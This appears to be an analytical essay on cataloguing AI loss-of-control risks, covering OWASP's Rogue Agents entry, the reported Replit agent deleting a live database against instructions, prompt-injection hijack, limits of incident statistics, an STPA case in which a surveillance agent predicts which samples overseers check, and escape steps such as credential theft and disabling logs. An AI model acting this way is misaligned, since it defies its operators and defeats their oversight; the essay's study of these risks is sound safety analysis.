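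PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a security company's summary of the entry, explains that the entry covers what an agent does once its behaviour has departed from its purpose, not the intrusion that may have started the change. The patterns include pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to comply, taking over a workflow, working with other agents against the operator, and making unauthorised copies of itself. Another is reward hacking, which means doing well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, a company's agent is told to cut costs and deletes the backups to save on storage.

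The launch post cites one event for this entry, the "Replit meltdown". Kumar and colleagues write that in July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, after its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The user had given the agent a coding task, and it ran several damaging commands without asking for approval of each.

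Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that the risks on the list "are not theoretical". The Replit incident supports this for the risk that agents act against instructions. It is weaker evidence of misalignment, because an agent that had lost track of its instructions could have done the same. It is not evidence that agents copy themselves or conspire.

Kumar and colleagues' registry adds 92 records of failures without an adversary, 87 of which caused real harm. But many of these have little to do with language models. The system itself acted in 82 of the 92, and in 44 of those it was a machine operating in the physical world without generative AI. The other 38 were failures by generative systems, and 34 of them caused harm. These are useful evidence that agents can do damage without an attacker, but damage such as a deleted database is much less serious than losing the ability to stop a system.

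A neighbouring entry, Agent Goal Hijack, covers attacks in which an outsider redirects an agent, and the launch post's example is EchoLeak. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in a document, and an agent that reads it starts sending out customer files every night. This is a hijack, and deleting the document should end it. If the agent continues after the document is gone, it has become a rogue agent in OWASP's sense, and the operator has to stop or replace it. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, because a copy of the instruction may remain in the agent's memory.

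So an attacker may be involved in either entry, and summaries of Rogue Agents differ about how much that matters. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* includes both agents that drift and compromised agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* says that the agent appears legitimate while it does harm. Kumar and colleagues' rule also covers agents that an adversary operates. Under that rule, Claude could count as a rogue agent in the Mexican breach, even though it was largely doing what its user asked. OWASP's own round-up didn't use the label for that breach.

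The number of events under Rogue Agents therefore doesn't measure how often AI systems cause harm on their own. Adding a second field for whether an outsider was involved would help more than narrowing the definition, because investigators often won't know the cause at first.

In June 2026 Google DeepMind published an ATT&CK-style taxonomy of rogue AI behaviour, which relies partly on forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, according to The Stack.

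### What zero cases can show

Nobody has recorded a catastrophic loss of control, so forecasts are hard to avoid. The 6,639 incidents that OWASP sorted for its 2026 list allow a rough check of how strongly that absence suggests the risk is small.

Suppose a share *p* of all incidents are of the catastrophic kind. If the incidents are independent, the chance of finding none among *n* of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

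(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 6,639 incidents, the bound is 3/6,639, or about 0.045%. A share larger than that would probably have produced at least one case.

The expected loss also depends on the size of the harm. Suppose the catastrophic event is 100,000 times worse than a typical incident, for example a loss of $1 billion rather than $10,000. At the upper bound, it would add 0.00045 × 100,000, or about 45 times the loss from a typical incident, to the average loss per incident. An event that appears nowhere in the record could then account for 98% of the expected loss. An event that killed a million people would be far more than 100,000 times worse than a leaked file, so its share could be even larger.

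The table shows how the result depends on the number of incidents, with the same severity throughout.

| Independent incidents, none catastrophic | Upper bound on the share | Largest expected loss it allows, relative to a typical incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 times |
| 6,639 | 0.045% | 45 times |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | Equal |

The bound would take 300,000 incidents without a catastrophe to fall to the level of ordinary losses. The calculation shows only that the record can't rule out a dominant risk. It doesn't show that the expected loss is 45 times the typical one, because the true share could be zero.

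The bound is doubtful because it assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones. A bound calculated from thousands of carriage accident reports in the 1880s would have been useless for predicting motorway pile-ups in the 1960s. The incidents in OWASP's collection mostly involve systems that probably could not have escaped human control whatever their operators did, so they are poor evidence about more capable systems with wider permissions.

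Publication bias is another problem, and it also affects the ATLAS case studies. Kumar and colleagues warn that counts in their registry depend on who publishes, and they decline to estimate failure rates from them. One research website supplies the largest block of records. Among generative systems that acted, 24% of records involved real harm, but the figure rises to 40% when the ten largest sources are left out. The 24% figure is based on 81 harmful cases and still changes that much, so a bound based on no cases deserves little trust.

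Dependence between records weakens it further. Several records may come from one campaign or one research team, so 6,639 records may carry only as much information as 1,000 independent ones, in which case the first row of the table would apply.

Some catastrophes would also be missing from any such collection. Nobody would file a gradual loss of oversight in the vulnerability databases that OWASP used. If a system successfully hid its behaviour, that behaviour would go unreported. Human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so any collection that people can read will contain no cases of it.

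Better reporting wouldn't remove all of these difficulties. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA warns that its long-running voluntary aviation reporting scheme can't show the total frequency of events. Engineers in aviation and similar industries don't rely on incident counts alone, and they also have ways of looking for accidents that haven't happened.

### Hazard analysis that starts from the controls

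One of these methods is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which rests on STAMP, a theory of accidents that the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed. In her view, an accident happens when the controls on a system fail to keep it within safe limits, which can happen even if every part works as designed. Analysts therefore begin with the controls a system needs and ask how each could fail, and they don't need an attacker or a previous accident to do this.

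Barrett and colleagues, who worked in a programme run by the organisation Arcadia Impact, applied the method to loss of control in December 2025. Their worked case is hypothetical. An intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read the chats of people it suspects of planning terrorism and to flag bomb threats to a human officer. The analysis has four steps:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area. The hazard, a state of the system that could lead to the loss, is a bomb threat that nobody has identified.
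2. **Draw the control structure.** Human overseers check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare them with intelligence from other sources. They can change the agent's instructions, adjust its sensitivity to certain terms, update it or take it out of service.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** An overseer can fail to act when action is necessary, act when it isn't, act at the wrong time, or keep an action going for too long or too short a time.
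4. **Explain how each could come about.** Barrett and colleagues look for causes in the overseers, in the agent, and in the channels for orders and feedback between them.

The table pairs the unsafe actions with causes from their scenarios.

| Unsafe control action | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Overseers leave a faulty agent in service | They depend on it and keep using its output despite its errors |
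| They change an agent that was working | They miscalculate its error rate from the samples |
| They correct it too late | Testing and approval take so long that suspects have already changed their coded language |
| They return it to service too soon | The samples look good because the agent can predict which chats they will check |

Only the last cause involves anything like deception by the agent. In other scenarios, both the agent and its overseers mean well. In one, the agent has found better signs of bomb planning than the terms its overseers chose, so it stops relying on those terms. The overseers notice and force it to use the terms again, which makes a missed threat more likely. In another, the agent doesn't flag chats when a flag would identify somebody, because its developers trained it to value privacy.

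Most of these failures would have no obvious place in a catalogue of attacks. The analysis also suggests defences before anything has gone wrong, such as choosing samples in a way the agent can't predict or keeping enough trained officers to do the work without it.

It can also help explain why a long quiet period may be dangerous. Barrett and colleagues describe regulators and companies that relax safeguards after a period without accidents, although the record may be due to luck. Leveson found that controls often decay in this way until an ordinary event exposes several weaknesses at once. Audits can find the decay before an accident happens. If officers check 200 samples a week in January and 20 in June, the manager has a warning sign even if no bomb has appeared.

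There is still little evidence for the method in AI. Leveson reports that in other systems it has found hazards that less structured methods missed, but Barrett and colleagues didn't compare it with any alternative. They found it straightforward to apply to an invented case, which is weak evidence that it would find the important hazards in a real agency. They acknowledge that no method of this kind can guarantee a complete list. The method also gives no probabilities, so a manager with 20 scenarios still has to decide which to deal with first.

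STAMP fits well partly because it defines loss of control broadly. The agency has lost control whenever the system leaves its safe limits, even if the cause is a badly chosen keyword that an officer could correct the next morning. People who worry about AI catastrophes usually mean a loss of control that can no longer be corrected. Barrett and colleagues say that their case concerns a system with an AI component, not a general loss of control over advanced AI. They consider it an open question whether the method would work for systems much more capable than people, since there may be no effective control structure for such a system. But they say an analysis could still be useful if it showed designers that they shouldn't build it.

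### Harms in which no step is an attack

Some harms involve neither an attacker nor a misbehaving system. Misinformation, which ranked near the top of OWASP's incident record, often occurs simply because a person believes a wrong answer. Dependence on AI systems can grow even less noticeably.

A country's hospitals, courts and tax offices could each hand more and more decisions to AI systems, saving money and having a defensible reason each time. After ten years, the experienced staff would have retired, and no office could switch its system off without stopping its work. The country would have lost control without an attack or a clear moment when it happened.

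Kulveit and others have argued that this could happen to society as a whole. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their argument: AI will outcompete people in the economy and in culture, and as people become less necessary to these systems, they will lose the means of keeping the systems in line with human values. This is a forecast, and nobody has observed the full process.

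Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. The most common severe sign, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At a rate of one in 2,000, for example, there would still be 5,000 such conversations in every ten million.

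In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner, and Claude supplied complete messages with instructions on when to send them. Some users later regretted sending them and said "it wasn't me". A catalogue could list this as "complete scripting", but it is hard to say whose technique it is, because the user asked for help and the assistant gave it.

There is also no obvious victim to report the harm, whereas security investigations often start with a victim's complaint. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe signs more often than to the average conversation. Developers often train models partly on such approval, so this feedback could encourage the harm.

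The moderate and severe signs became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations where users gave feedback. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but different people may have started giving feedback. They also examined one conversation at a time and measured mostly the potential for harm, so their results can't show whether a person, let alone a society, is losing the ability to decide.

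These slow harms do not meet the conditions for a technique list. A company has plenty of observations, since it can examine millions of conversations, but no one has a hostile goal, and no single step is worth blocking.

STPA does somewhat better. Barrett and colleagues list dependence on a system as a reason people may be unwilling to shut it down even when they know they should. Shutting it down may lose revenue, interrupt a public service, or damage the reputation of the manager who bought it. But STPA requires the analyst to identify a controller, and there may not be one when a harm is spread over thousands of organisations. Barrett and colleagues leave systems without a single controller for future work. An analysis could still show that nobody is responsible for monitoring the total harm, and a government could assign that responsibility.

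Regular measurements would probably be more useful here than a list of steps. A hospital could record how long it takes to return to manual work and when it last tried. A regulator that collected these figures from every hospital could see dependence growing even if each hospital thought it was doing fine.

### The case for a technique list anyway

Technique lists can still help with loss of control. An AI system that tried to escape its operator through a computer network would need to do many of the things human intruders do, such as obtaining passwords, reaching other machines and hiding its traces. A rule that detects password theft works whatever the thief's motive, so defenders could respond before settling whether an agent was misaligned, confused or hijacked. ATT&CK's existing entries were enough to label every action in Anthropic's study.

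Researchers could also develop a list before the first disaster. ATLAS's Feasible level already allows for this, and researchers can test whether an agent will disable a log or copy its own files. Companies could then report results for the same named steps. MITRE has extended ATT&CK to new goals before, adding the Impact tactic in 2019 as ransomware and attacks that destroy data became more common.

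That precedent is only partly encouraging, because MITRE added the column after the attacks had become a serious problem. A list of steps would be most useful against the active, visible part of a loss of control, and even there an agent that uses its own valid account may set off few alarms. Tests based on attacks can also miss harms that have no attacker. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 tests for AI agents in InjecAgent contain an attacker's instruction, so an agent could pass every one and still delete a database unprompted.

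The larger difficulty is that people can lose control by doing nothing. In the intelligence agency case, a list of techniques could include an agent that behaves well only when it expects to be checked. The list would have no entry for an officer who sees the agent's errors but leaves it running because the office can't manage without it.
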